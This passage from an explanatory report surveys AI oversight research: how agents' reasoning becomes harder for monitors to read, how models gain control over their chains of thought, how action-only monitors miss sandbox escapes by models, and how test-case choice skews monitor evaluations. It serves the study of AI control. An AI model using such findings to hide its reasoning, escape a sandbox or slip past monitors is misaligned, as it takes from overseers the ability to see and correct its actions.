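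*cr* + (1 − *c*)*s*

| | *c* | *r* | *s* | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old monitor, old agent | 90% | 90% | 30% | 84% |
| New monitor, old agent | 90% | 98% | 40% | 92% |
| New monitor, new agent | 60% | 98% | 40% | 75% |

A developer who tests both monitors on records from the old agent sees the catch rate rise from 84% to 92%. In use, the new monitor catches only 75% because it is watching the new agent, even though it is better than the old monitor at both parts of the job. Testing whether monitoring keeps up therefore requires measuring the agent as well.

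### Why better models become harder to read

A monitor can learn less from an agent's reasoning if the agent becomes able to solve harder problems without writing anything down, or if it gains more control over what it writes. In its November 2026 study, OpenAI examined how each stage of a model's development affects these two abilities.

Silent reasoning improved as pretraining did. Developers measure the success of pretraining by perplexity, which for a text of *N* tokens is

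exp(−(1/*N*) · Σᵢ log *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. OpenAI found that base models with lower perplexity reason better without writing, and that some changes to the network's design add to the effect. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the same correlation and asks every leading developer to publish it for its own models.

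This matters for automatic improvement because pretraining is designed to lower perplexity. The progress that makes a language model a better monitor also makes the next agent harder to monitor, without anyone intending it. In the autumn, the UK AI Security Institute found a large jump in models' ability to solve mathematics problems without written working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, explains that the researchers rated problems by the time a strong competition student would need. Earlier models could solve problems of up to about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems of about 40 minutes.

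Models' control over their reasoning has also grown quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at following instructions about what their reasoning should contain, and called this good news for monitoring. Larger models had somewhat more control, but further training and longer reasoning reduced it. Six months later, newer models had much more control. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on GPT-6 Astra's system card, quotes OpenAI's results for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. The November study found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase this control.

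*Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) gives reason to worry about an agent's ability to control its reasoning, even if the agent doesn't use this ability to hide anything. The paper compares the open model gpt-oss-20b with a version that had more control over its reasoning. The second version revealed less about what it was doing even when nobody had told it to conceal anything, apparently because it left some of its tasks out of its reasoning. Shorter reasoning explained part of the difference on some tests, but a gap remained when comparing reasoning of similar length.

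People disagree about how much of Astra's decline follows from capability alone. OpenAI attributes it to a jump in intelligence and denies putting direct pressure on the reasoning during training. *Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that capability explains a large part of the decline, but argues that the drop is too big to fit the earlier trend. Another possible cause is recurrent depth, a design in which a model passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly before it writes a token. OpenAI replies that Astra uses little recurrent depth and that the effect on monitoring was minimal.

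If capability alone makes agents harder to read, every developer will face the problem, and only new methods of oversight can offset it. If the design or the training data is partly responsible, a developer can choose differently, though the resulting agent would probably perform somewhat worse. OpenAI's November study points to both kinds of cause, so developers likely have some influence over how quickly agents become harder to read.

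They may also be able to reverse some of it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) introduces additional training that makes a model's reasoning more informative about its behaviour. The method never uses a monitor's verdicts, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. It substantially restored monitorability in models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. In ordinary models, it helped both reasoning monitors and probes predict behaviour on three benchmarks. The result is promising for safety work, but the improvement required additional training and so was not automatic.

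### What monitors still catch

The decline depends on what the monitor can see. OpenAI tested Astra with one monitor that read only its reasoning, one that saw only its actions and outputs, and one that saw both. The reasoning-only monitor did worse than it had with earlier models, while the action-only monitor reportedly did better. The combined monitor, which is the kind OpenAI uses in practice, still worked reliably, according to Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at the company. In one test, Astra had to solve a mathematics problem unrelated to its main task, and a combined monitor that had been told to look for such problems detected this every time.

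OpenAI concludes that Astra cannot yet hide complicated reasoning inside innocent text, so misbehaviour that requires long reasoning should remain visible. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that an agent can write down harmless parts of a harmful plan, as a conspirator can keep a train timetable in a notebook that the police will read. The objection is sound, so a model may be able to plan more unnoticed than the problems it can solve silently would suggest. But the plan must still lead to actions, which a monitor may catch. OpenAI warns that further declines of this size would soon leave it much less confident in its present monitors.

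A monitor that sees only an agent's actions can also miss misbehavior. In another of the institute's tests, researchers asked models to escape a simulated sandbox (an environment that restricts what an agent can access and do) while a monitor checked only their actions. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网科技 reports. The model refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly every case in which an escape required the most complex actions.

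OpenAI's results for actions look better than the institute's, but the two studies used different tasks, models and monitors. Both results are compatible with the idea that monitors do well when misbehaviour takes many visible steps and worse when it takes only a few.

A better monitor also helps if the agents stay the same. In *Multi-Agent AI Control* (Makins, Angelini and colleagues, 2026), which tested groups of agents, a stronger monitor cut the rate of undetected harm more than tenfold compared with a weak one, but remained imperfect. The simplest argument for automatic improvement predicts this kind of gain, and a developer with access to a better monitor should use it.

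UK AISI became more pessimistic about oversight during 2026. In May, its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* judged that existing techniques "largely work well" for the systems of the time. It also identified more than twenty ways they could stop working, and warned that some losses could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track the properties involved. The experts interviewed disagreed about whether monitoring actions would be enough to prevent harm, and about whether models will eventually reason entirely in their activations. The full report, *Loss of Oversight* by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, expected the properties that oversight relies on to weaken unless developers intervened. By December, after further pre-release tests of models, Taylor and colleagues found that some of these properties were weakening faster than they had expected. They still consider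 monitoring useful, but see no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### How the test cases shape the result

Any claim that monitors are keeping up with the models they oversee rests on tests with examples of misbehaviour, and the choice of examples can decide the result. In the experiment mentioned earlier, from *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026), one monitor's miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23% depending on the examples chosen.

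Such a wide range makes it hard to compare generations of monitors. The monitor had almost no room to improve on the easiest cases, so a much better successor would have scored nearly the same. The hardest cases could show an improvement clearly, but nobody knows how closely they resemble what a misbehaving agent would do. Artificial records can contain traces of how researchers made them, such as an agent's mention of a "side task" that appears nowhere in the instructions the monitor can see. Griffin and colleagues therefore want developers to justify their choice of test cases separately before drawing conclusions about real use, and they consider how to do this convincingly an open problem.

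The capability gap in the experiment also favoured the monitor. The monitor was a system built from GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had once used on real traffic, and the agent was a much weaker open model (Faisal, *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*, 2026). The researchers had also prepared the cases against other monitors, not the one they were testing. Developers now typically use one frontier agent to monitor another, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), so most monitors in use do not have this capability advantage. A test that pairs a strong monitor with a weak agent may therefore understate their miss rate, even if its cases are otherwise realistic.
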